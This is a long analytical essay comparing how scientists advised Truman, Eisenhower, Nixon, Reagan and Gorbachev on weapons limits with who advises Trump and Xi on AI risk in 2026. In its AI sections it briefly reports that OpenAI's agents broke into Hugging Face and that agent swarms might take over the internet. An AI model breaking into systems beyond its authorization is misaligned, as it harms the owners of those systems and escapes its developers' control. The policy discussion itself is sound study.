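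The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but none of the eight members present wanted to make that effort. In the same report they asked for more atomic bombs for use on the battlefield, so they were not opposed to nuclear weapons as such.

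The eight disagreed about what to do instead. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They hoped to set an example, and thought the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its existing atomic bombs if the example failed. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. A country would have to test a design to be sure it worked, and the United States had just detected a Soviet test from outside Soviet territory. It could therefore probably detect a violation without sending inspectors into the Soviet Union.

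The Commission was also divided. Its chairman, Lilienthal, sent Truman a memorandum in which three members opposed the bomb, while Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and build the bomb if that failed (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Two weeks later, Strauss left out the approach to Moscow in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949). He argued that America had to be as well armed as any possible enemy, and that a government of atheists would not give up a weapon on moral grounds. The Commission had warned that perhaps ten such bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but Strauss wrote that newer studies suggested it would take many hundreds.

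Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson to advise him. By 19 January, before they reported, he had decided that a Joint Chiefs of Staff paper in favour of the bomb made good sense. The final meeting, on 31 January 1950, took seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. McGeorge Bundy, formerly John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, tells the story in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. The story comes from Gordon Arneson, Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson.

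In an interview for the Truman Library, Arneson recalled that Acheson talked at length with opponents of the hydrogen bomb, including Oppenheimer, Lilienthal and James Conant, another of the six, but was not persuaded. Acheson could not see why Stalin would follow an American example, and they had no good answer. They also kept strictly to the rules of secrecy and did not lobby. Supporters of the bomb did lobby, including Senator Brien McMahon, who sent Truman a letter of about 5,000 words.

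Acheson's doubt was well founded. According to sakharov.space, a site about the physicist Andrei Sakharov, a Soviet group had been designing a hydrogen bomb since June 1948. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* adds that Soviet leaders took reports from their spy Klaus Fuchs as proof of an intensive American effort, well before Truman ordered one. An American renunciation would have had to convince leaders who already believed the United States was working hard on the bomb.

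The idea from Fermi and Rabi was better, because it did not rely on Soviet goodwill. Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, but that someone should also have given him this one, in the form of a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. No record shows that anyone asked either physicist to explain it further. Stalin might well have refused, and Bundy does not claim otherwise. Truman might have refused too, given the recent Berlin blockade and the communist victory in China. But there was little risk in trying. The physicist Herbert York later calculated that even if the Americans had done nothing until the Soviets first tested a hydrogen bomb, they would have had time to catch up. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war, raised the idea of a test ban with Acheson in early 1952, but it went no further, and the first American test was by then only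 months away.

### How Eisenhower changed his advisers

Fallout from hydrogen bomb tests was a problem that ordinary voters could understand. In February 1954 an American test in the Pacific showered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout, and pressure to stop testing grew around the world. According to Benjamin Greene's book *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, Eisenhower strongly wanted an agreement to stop testing, but his early scientific advisers resisted.

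Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, controlled most of the scientific advice that reached President Eisenhower. James Killian, who later became Eisenhower's science adviser, recalled that the president's only real science advice had come through Strauss (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with James Killian, 1986*, 1986). *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (Strauss, 1957) supports this, recording that Eisenhower had put off several nuclear decisions one morning until he could get Strauss's view.

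Time's *The Clean Bomb* reports that in June 1957 Strauss took Teller, Lawrence and a colleague, Mark Mills, to the White House for 45 minutes. They told Eisenhower that with more tests they could build bombs that produced almost no fallout. If that was true, a test ban would prevent an improvement that its supporters ought to want. Within days Eisenhower was predicting "an absolutely clean bomb" in public, according to *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, from the source notes for Brotherhood of the Bomb, a history of these physicists. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had heard the same appeal and urged him not to change course on the ban.

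The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and Eisenhower began to look for other advice. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records that on 29 October Rabi told him, with Strauss in the room, that accepting the views of Teller and Lawrence had been a great mistake. Rabi wanted to stop testing because he thought more tests would improve Soviet bombs faster than American ones and so reduce the American lead. Eisenhower asked whether the two groups of scientists respected each other and told them to work out a common view.

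Eisenhower appointed James Killian as his science adviser and gave a new President's Science Advisory Committee direct access to the White House. In April 1958 the committee advised him that halting nuclear tests after that summer's series would be greatly to America's technical advantage. This argument was easier for a president to use than the one Oppenheimer's committee had made in 1949 against developing the hydrogen bomb, because he could repeat it to generals.

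*Eisenhower's Scientists*, a study in *Foreign Policy Analysis*, treats the two groups as rivals for an official channel. The group on the outside waits for a shock, such as Sputnik, that discredits the group on the inside. Greene (2015), in *Captive of a Scientific‐Technological Elite*, stresses how much a few advisers' monopoly on technical conclusions had held the president back. On either account, the new committee removed Eisenhower's reason for thinking a ban was unwise, and did not have to persuade him that one was desirable.

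### The seismologists disagree

The US government still insisted on knowing whether it could detect Soviet cheating. In July and August 1958, scientists from eight countries, four from each bloc, met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998) notes that the American team included an opponent of a ban (Lawrence), a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman, James Fisk. The team agreed with their Soviet colleagues that a detection system could work. According to the National Security Archive (2003), about 170 control posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after the scientists agreed, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The two countries and Britain began negotiating a permanent ban that autumn.

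Underground explosions were the weak point. Each year between 20 and 100 earthquakes on land would look like a five-kiloton bomb, according to the experts' report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*. Inspectors would have to visit such sites and search 40 to 80 square miles around each. The experts had based their conclusions about underground tests on a single 1.7-kiloton explosion. After new American tests in October 1958 provided more data, American seismologists concluded that small explosions were harder to identify than the Geneva experts had assumed.

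Moscow refused for months to consider the new data. When the scientists met again in November 1959, they disagreed about almost everything, along national lines. One dispute concerned how strongly an explosion of a given size shakes the ground. The Americans related the seismic magnitude *M* to the yield *Y* in kilotons by

*M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

and the Soviet team, which left out the smaller explosions and adjusted some other readings, preferred

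*M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*.

The two formulas give the same answer at about 45 kilotons. At one kiloton, the size a cheat might choose, the Soviet formula predicts a magnitude of 4.2 and the American one 3.65. Small earthquakes are far more common than larger ones, so the difference was important. The American scientists estimated that about 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide would be stronger than a one-kiloton test, while the Soviet scientists' final figure was 3,000.

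The scientists also argued about whether a country could hide an underground test. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, had helped develop a theory that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. A 300-kiloton explosion could then pass for a one-kiloton explosion. Soviet scientists replied that the cavity would make no difference or might even strengthen the signal.

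Both teams had instructions from their governments, and the Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, treated the 1958 report almost as a treaty that nobody could reopen. Even so, the scientists did more than argue for what their governments wanted. Hans Bethe, one of the best-known American supporters of a ban, defended the cavity theory alongside Latter, who opposed one. Brown and Bethe had also warned that burying a test, which engineers had first tried as a way to avoid fallout, might be the best way to conceal it. Bethe gave this evidence against his own cause, which is a good reason to trust him. Soviet scientists had less freedom to do this. In June 1960, American officials regretted that Moscow had disavowed what its own scientists had said about joint seismic research, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

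The disagreement about earthquakes became an argument about how many inspections to allow. In the early 1960s Washington usually asked for 20 a year, enough to cover a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. It later came down to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three at most. By then both numbers were partly political. Eisenhower had wanted inspectors partly to open up Soviet society, and Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak his country was, a fear that better seismographs could not have eased.

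### A ban on what everyone could see

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set aside the harder problem of underground nuclear tests and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. State Department (1958) records include an earlier proposal, made during the Geneva conference, to ban tests that spread fallout but allow underground ones, so that the United States could keep improving its warheads.

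Science made that treaty possible, but its timing depended on politics. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, voters feared fallout, and Kennedy hoped to put pressure on China before it tested a bomb. The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty on condition that American underground testing continued. Teller campaigned against it, but the Senate approved it 80 to 19.

CEPA's *Sakharov a Russian Hero for Our Time* recounts that Sakharov begged Khrushchev not to test the largest bomb ever built. Khrushchev told him to leave politics to others and went ahead with the test in October 1961. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that in 1962 he passed on a suggestion to revive the idea of a partial test ban, and that officials welcomed it. He may have helped bring about the ban, although Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial ban until the late spring of 1963. If so, Sakharov had more success when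 he asked for a limit that Khrushchev could accept.

The powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor such tests about as well as negotiators had wanted in 1963. The American advisers were honest about their uncertainty, and given the evidence available in 1959, they were probably right to be cautious. But their caution helped prevent a complete ban that could have been verified within a few years.

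### Nixon gives up germ weapons

The next success involved less argument. In 1963 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, spent a summer working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the Army's centre for biological weapons, he heard that germs could kill on a large scale for much less money than nuclear weapons. Meselson saw this as a reason to get rid of biological weapons, because the United States could already afford nuclear weapons and a cheap alternative would mainly help poorer enemies. He helped organise a petition from about 5,000 scientists asking Lyndon Johnson to review US policy on such weapons, but Johnson did not change it.

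When Richard Nixon took office in 1969, his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, already knew Meselson from Harvard. That spring the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons. Meselson sent Kissinger his arguments, and a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended giving up biological weapons and destroying the stocks. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option. On 25 November, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, Nixon renounced all biological warfare, limited research to defence, and ordered the military to dispose of its biological weapons.

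Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), which reconstructs the review, describes several other possible causes. Thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah in 1968, apparently from nerve gas. The government faced heavy criticism for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Nixon also thought he was giving up very little. His speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The scientists gave a president who wanted a popular gesture a good military reason for making it, and they probably did not have to overcome a strong preference for keeping the weapons.

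### Soviet biologists and the secret programme

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It banned making or stockpiling germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. Around the same time, Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was telling Leonid Brezhnev's government that new genetic methods could produce much better germ weapons.

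According to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), one of Ovchinnikov's reasons was that military money could rebuild Soviet biology, which was far behind after Stalin's government had suppressed genetics. The Soviet government later set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and the wider programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans had kept a secret programme as well.

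So an expert with privileged access helped turn a new agreement into a cover for an arms race. The programme was secret, so other Soviet scientists could hardly argue against it. Secrecy had also weakened opponents of the hydrogen bomb in Washington, but their objections at least reached Truman.

Trust between scientists did not protect them from being misled. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson spoke to Soviet doctors in the 1980s and considered the meat explanation plausible. He later led an expedition to the city, and in 1994 his team showed that most of the victims had been downwind of a military laboratory on a single day.

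### Reagan's shield

Teller had known Ronald Reagan since 1967, when Reagan, the new governor of California, visited the Livermore weapons laboratory. In September 1982 Teller went to the White House to ask for more support for a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which he thought could destroy missiles in flight. On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme to make nuclear weapons obsolete. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars".

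Teller's influence is easy to exaggerate. Reagan had for years disliked relying on nuclear retaliation, and the Joint Chiefs had encouraged his interest in missile defence a month before the speech. His science adviser, George Keyworth, whom Teller had supported for the job, learned of the announcement only days ahead. Reagan had already chosen the goal when Teller assured him that it was technically achievable. Many physicists disagreed, but they could no longer tell the president through Killian's committee, which Nixon had abolished in 1973 after some members opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that scientists would need at least another decade of research even to judge whether lasers and particle beams could stop missiles. The laser Teller had promoted never worked as he had promised.

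### Gorbachev's physicists

Soviet weapons designers wanted money for their own missile shield. Two physicists told Mikhail Gorbachev that he did not need to copy Reagan's plan, because decoys and extra warheads would defeat a shield for much less than the shield would cost. They were Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, and Roald Sagdeev, who ran its space research institute. Both had studied missile defence with a group of Soviet scientists since 1983 and had exchanged views with American critics of the plan.

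Gorbachev took some time to act on this. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan discussed abolishing nuclear weapons but failed to agree, because Gorbachev insisted on keeping missile defence research in the laboratory. In February 1987 he dropped that condition for a deal on medium-range missiles, a step that Sakharov, who had just returned from internal exile, was publicly urging. This led to the treaty of December 1987 that eliminated those missiles. Gorbachev also had economic reasons to compromise, and the US Congress was already cutting Reagan's budget for missile defence. But his physicists gave him grounds to think he could compromise safely.

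Velikhov also worked on testing. The Soviet Union had stopped its tests in August 1985, and Reagan refused to join, partly because his government doubted that anyone could verify a ban. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy made an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group. By July American seismologists were running instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Velikhov had obtained permission for this despite the Soviet military's objections.

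The stations proved that the Soviet government would let foreigners with seismographs into one of its most secret regions, which Khrushchev had refused to do. They monitored little testing, because the Soviet Union had paused its tests, and the Americans had to switch off their instruments when Soviet testing resumed in February 1987. Reagan never joined the halt. In 1988 the two governments ran their own joint experiments at the test sites.

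### Do experts persuade leaders, or do leaders choose experts?

Peter Haas gave the best-known general explanation in a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*. He argued that when a problem is too technical for leaders to know what their interests are, they turn to experts, and that an epistemic community, or network of experts, can define those interests for them if its members agree. The 1958 Geneva meeting partly fits this explanation, but the 1959 meeting doesn't, because the two teams could not agree on which seismographs to trust.

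In the same issue, Emanuel Adler described how such ideas spread between countries. In his account, a small group of American strategists and scientists developed the theory of arms control around 1960, the Kennedy administration adopted it, and Soviet officials gradually learned it, partly from scientists. He credited this process with the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. A few years earlier, Soviet leaders had found the idea of such limits strange because they did not see why anyone should object to a defence.

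In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista argues that the effect of friendships and regular contacts between American and Soviet scientists depended on how each country was governed. American scientists could easily reach officials, legislators and the press, but so could their opponents, and an idea accepted in one office could be rejected in another. Soviet scientists had very few ways to influence policy, but if one of them persuaded the general secretary, hardly anyone could stop the policy. This explains fairly well why Velikhov achieved more than his American friends and why Ovchinnikov did so much damage.

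Sceptics reply that leaders choose advisers who tell them what they want to hear, so the advice has no effect of its own. Reagan and Teller are their best example, and Nixon's treatment of his science committee is another. Gorbachev, too, promoted people who shared his hopes. Eisenhower is the hardest case for the sceptics. He wanted a test ban, but for several years he deferred to Strauss's circle, who told him it was a mistake. If he had only wanted agreeable advice, he would have replaced them long before Sputnik.

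### What the cases have in common

| Decision | Access to the leader | Agreement among scientists | Remedy on offer | Contact between the two sides' scientists | What the leader already wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truman builds the hydrogen bomb | Mostly through officials | Split | An American example, or a pledge that nobody developed | None | Not to fall behind |
| Eisenhower and Kennedy seek a test ban and get a partial one | Direct after Sputnik | Split | A ban that needs no inspectors | Formal and often hostile | A ban |
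| Nixon gives up germ weapons | Through Kissinger and an official panel | Fairly broad | Rely on nuclear weapons instead | Unimportant | A popular gesture at low cost |
| Brezhnev's government expands germ weapons | Direct for Ovchinnikov | No open debate | None | None about the secret programme | Not to fall behind |
| Reagan begins missile defence | Direct for Teller, poor for critics | Split | Critics preferred existing treaties | Critics met Soviet scientists | A defence against missiles |
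| Gorbachev compromises | Direct | Physicists against weapons designers | Cheap countermeasures | Close | Lower military spending |

Scientists needed access to leaders, but access was not enough, since Acheson gave Oppenheimer hours of his time and still disagreed. Full agreement among scientists matters less than one might expect. Eisenhower and Kennedy both pursued a test ban while famous physicists denounced it. Disagreement hurts the case for limits most when the leader hears only one side, or when the opponents' arguments match what he already wants.

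The remedy seems to have mattered more than either. In all three successes, advisers could show that the country would be reasonably safe even if its rival cheated or refused to follow. In 1963 the United States could detect a forbidden test from outside the Soviet Union. In 1969 it had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack, and in 1987 Soviet decoys could defeat an American missile shield. The six advisers of 1949 tried to offer a similar assurance by pointing to the atomic stockpile, but Truman did not believe it was enough.

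The earlier example of two racing states shows why this helps. At a 10% danger of catastrophe, each state needed to be 53% confident that its rival would slow down before doing so itself. If advisers found a way to halve what a state loses by slowing down while its rival races, 36% confidence would be enough.

Contact between scientists was useful when it produced something a leader could see, such as a joint report or a seismograph in Kazakhstan. But it could not bind governments; in 1960, for example, the Soviet government disavowed its own experts.

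Leaders' prior aims complicate the comparison. In these cases, scientists did not persuade any leader who was eager for a weapon to give it up. They helped leaders who already wanted a limit, or who did not care much for the weapon, to act. Six decisions are too few to prove a general rule, and historians have paid attention to them partly because the scientists were so prominent. Still, the pattern is a reason not to expect one good briefing to change a president's mind.

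### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Scientists could promise Kennedy and Nixon that being cheated would be tolerable, but they cannot yet promise a president the same about a cap on AI training. If advocates of racing are right that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, a president who slowed down AI would have no equivalent of Nixon's nuclear arsenal to fall back on.

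A hydrogen bomb also had to be exploded before anyone could rely on it, and the explosion could be detected around the world. Fermi and Rabi based their proposal on that fact. A laboratory can train a dangerous model without any comparable event. Large training runs need a great deal of equipment, but the amount falls every year, so a limit on training would become harder to check, whereas improvements in seismology made a test ban easier to check.

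The physicists of 1949 were also more certain about the danger of the hydrogen bomb than AI researchers are about the danger of AI. They doubted that the bomb would work, but could calculate roughly how many square miles it would destroy if it did. Few people doubt that more capable AI systems will work, but nobody can calculate the chance that they will escape control.

Germ weapons and bomb tests had no commercial market. Nixon could close the germ weapons programme because his own government ran it, and no industry lost its main product. AI companies have investors and users who would resist a limit, and many of the relevant experts work for those companies. Expert self-interest is only partly new, however, because Teller and Lawrence were also defending the work of their own laboratories.

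In one way the nuclear cases are too discouraging as a guide to AI. A hydrogen bomb threatened the enemy, so a government that gave it up alone gave the enemy an advantage. An AI system that escapes control could harm the country that built it. If advisers can persuade a leader of that, they give the leader a reason to restrain domestic laboratories whatever the rival does, which none of the scientists who advised Truman could do.

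## Who advises Trump, Xi and Putin on AI, and what do they say?

It is hard to find out whether anyone is telling Trump, Xi or Putin that an AI system that escaped control could harm the country that built it. Truman's advisers wrote memoranda that archives later made public. For today's leaders, the evidence consists of guest lists, speeches, official summaries of meetings, and what unnamed officials tell reporters. These sources can show that an expert had a chance to speak to a leader, and often what the expert says in public. They seldom show what the expert said in private, and a leader who then does what the expert wanted may have had other reasons.

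### A task force without AI scientists

Trump's newest advisory body is the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He is a lawyer who once chaired the agency that regulates the stock market. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) names three vice chairs. Andrew Ferguson, another lawyer, chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist, runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. JD Vance, Scott Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also serve. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, advises from outside, as does David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's "AI czar" until March.

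None of them is an AI researcher. Michael's office oversees defence research, which gives him access to many scientists, but the government has not said which ones the force consults. The force will reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Most of the scientists who know the strongest models work for those companies, so the force will probably get much of its technical advice from firms that a limit would restrict.

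The task force has good access, since it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump wrote that it exists to keep America ahead, but its charter also requires it to plan for "SI-enabled threats to our society" without causing overregulation. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that a report on risks and opportunities was due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, adds that the report will determine what the federal government is responsible for. Trump will therefore probably meet Xi in Miami before the task force reports.

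Clayton has publicly opposed slowing down. He told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Asked on CNBC about a coordinated slowdown, he said, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy." Vance may have thought more about the danger than his colleagues. In the 2025 interview where he wondered whether China would pause, he said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by a former OpenAI researcher and others in which a race with China can end in human extinction. He evidently took from it that the race was a problem, but he did not conclude that the United States should stop first.

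### The science office, the council and the testing centre

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is the official route for scientific advice. Its director, Michael Kratsios, studied politics and worked for the investor Peter Thiel and then Scale AI. He has consistently advised against international control. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that he led the American delegation to the summit in February 2026 and argued there for rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty".

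Trump also has a President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a distant successor to the committee that advised Eisenhower on nuclear testing. He re-established it in January 2025 with Kratsios and Sacks as its chairmen. Most of the first members, whom he named in March 2026, were technology executives and investors, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Larry Ellison of Oracle. John Martinis, a physicist with a Nobel Prize for work on quantum circuits, was one of the few scientists. Unlike Eisenhower's scientists, who did not sell nuclear weapons, several members of Trump's council have companies that sell chips, computing or AI models.

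The US government's best technical evidence on AI probably comes from below the level of the president's advisers, at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025), which tests advanced models. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to let the centre evaluate early versions of their models before release. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release if the developer agrees. Newsday reports that less than two weeks earlier he had postponed a signing ceremony for a similar policy because he worried it could make America lose its lead.

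Outsiders cannot tell how worrying the results are. In August the White House decided to share its framework for vetting models only with the participating companies (Forlini, 2026). An evaluation the centre published in September 2025 found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. That may well be true, but it also gives a president a reason to think America is ahead. If the centre has found signs that an American model resists human control, it has not said so publicly, though it may have told Trump privately.

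### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower development of AI. His reasons were AI's growing ability to build its successors and the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ blasts data center opposition* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and that companies would need the government's help with international coordination. But in 2017, Altman had cited a supposed Chinese crash programme to justify asking for public money.

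Trump heard this advice and rejected it within two days. On Sunday he warned against slowing down, though he was not against some guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). On Monday he wrote six posts calling the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. *'I am the hoax buster'* (RTL Today, 2026) reports that he compared it to warnings about climate change and to the investigation of his ties to Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

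Trump's phrase "sick conspiracy" resembles what some of his allies had been saying. Sacks blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop", according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*. But Trump could have come up with the phrase on his own, since he has called inconvenient claims hoaxes for a decade.

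Huang has called the risks of AI overblown. On the Monday of the posts, Trump phoned him during a live interview and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". The call shows that the two men are friendly, but it came after Trump had started posting, so it does not show that Huang gave Trump the idea.

Huang's influence on chip sales is better documented. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. Huang met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences. Trump later told reporters that he had asked for 20% of the revenue and that Huang had bargained him down to 15%. Nobody has comparable evidence of a scientist changing Trump's mind about AI risk.

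Company heads had another chance to advise Trump on 29 September, when he received them at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The companies promised stronger internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to read the results. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the safeguards cover AI that gets into systems without its developer intending it to, as happened at Hugging Face.

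The accord allows for some of this to become law later, but it does not slow anyone down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Amodei had asked for a slower pace, but the accord provided for an auditor instead. He said on the day that the risks were very real and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

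In early November Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Reuters reported this in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), ten days before he met Xi in Shenzhen. Any of several developments since September could explain the softer tone: the task force had been at work for a month, the midterm elections had taken place after a campaign in which data centres were a major issue, and Bessent was preparing an agenda on testing for the Chinese. No public account connects the change to a particular briefing.

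Trump probably changed less than the two quotations suggest. He said in May that he wanted some guardrails, and said so again the day before he called the danger a hoax. In June, September and November, he accepted measures that did not limit the pace of development. He has not publicly withdrawn his claim that AI taking over the world is a hoax, or endorsed any limit meant to prevent a takeover. His advisers seem to have persuaded him that AI can cause security problems and political trouble, but there is no sign that they have persuaded him it could escape control.

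### The NSA asks for a pause

The clearest case of technical advice leading Trump's administration to seek a slowdown concerns encryption, which keeps bank transfers and government messages secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's testing centre that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics needed to break encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

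It is unclear whether every company paused. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the discoveries posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause. Clayton responded that cooperation between the companies and the government was essential to commercial leadership and national security.

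VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, the government restrains American laboratories more than its speeches suggest. Clayton oversees the NSA, and VandeHei reasonably infers that the agency's hidden role almost certainly helped him get the task force.

The private talks about encryption began in the summer, so some of Trump's officials were hearing that AI progress had become dangerous in at least one field around the time he was calling wider fears a hoax. It is not known whether anyone had told him. The officials had several advantages over scientists who warn about loss of control. They could name what was at risk, the government's own secrets as well as everyone else's. The companies with the relevant evidence brought it to them. The remedy affected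 only one line of research and required nothing of China.

A pause in one country, however, does not stop researchers elsewhere. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. American intelligence officials worried mainly that China would steal the work. Much Chinese encryption rests on similar mathematics, so a serious weakness could hurt both countries. None of the public accounts mentions telling Beijing, though the new incident channel might be a natural place to discuss such a weakness.

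### Two lectures to the Politburo

China has a more formal way for scientists to address its leader. The Politburo, the roughly two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, regularly holds study sessions where an expert lectures and then Xi speaks. Two of these sessions have been about AI.

Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, gave the lecture in October 2018. Xi afterwards called for more work on predicting and preventing AI's potential risks, and for AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable". Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, a specialist in computer vision and self-driving vehicles, lectured in April 2025. Xi said that AI's opportunities and risks were both unprecedented. He wanted faster work on laws, and systems to monitor the technology, warn of dangers early and respond to emergencies. But in the same speech he urged the Politburo to seize the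 decisive opportunity.

The official summaries name the lecturers and note that they made suggestions, but do not report what these were. The lecturers' other writings give some idea of their views. In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence, including the possibility that people could not control it. In 2017 Zheng argued for designs that keep a person in the loop, mostly because machines handle uncertainty poorly. Xi has therefore heard lectures from at least two scientists with some interest in human control of AI, but they may not have told him anything alarming. Party offices choose the speakers and review the lectures in advance, which makes it hard to raise unwelcome points in a study session.

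Businesspeople have similar access. Xi invited Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, to a meeting with entrepreneurs in February 2025. State media reported Xi's encouragement of private companies and named a few speakers, but Liang was not among them.

### The Chinese scientists who warn about losing control

Foreign accounts of Chinese thinking on AI safety often mention four other people. The evidence for their expertise and sincerity is better than the evidence that Xi listens to them.

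Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. The Economist reported in August 2024 that he considered AI a greater threat to human existence than nuclear or biological weapons. Two months earlier, Xi had written him a public letter to mark his 20 years of teaching in China, praising his work in training scientists and encouraging him to help the country become self-reliant in technology. Some observers took the letter as a sign that Xi shared Yao's fears, though the published text does not mention AI escaping control. Yao plainly has Xi's respect and could probably get a message to him, but what he has told Xi about the danger is unknown.

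Xue Lan, a public policy specialist at Tsinghua, has a more regular role. He is a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet, and has chaired the national expert committee on AI governance since 2019. That year the committee published principles in which it asked developers to keep AI safe and controllable, while also promoting its development. Xue favours "agile" rules that officials revise as the technology changes. He advises ministries, and his advice reaches Xi, if at all, through other officials.

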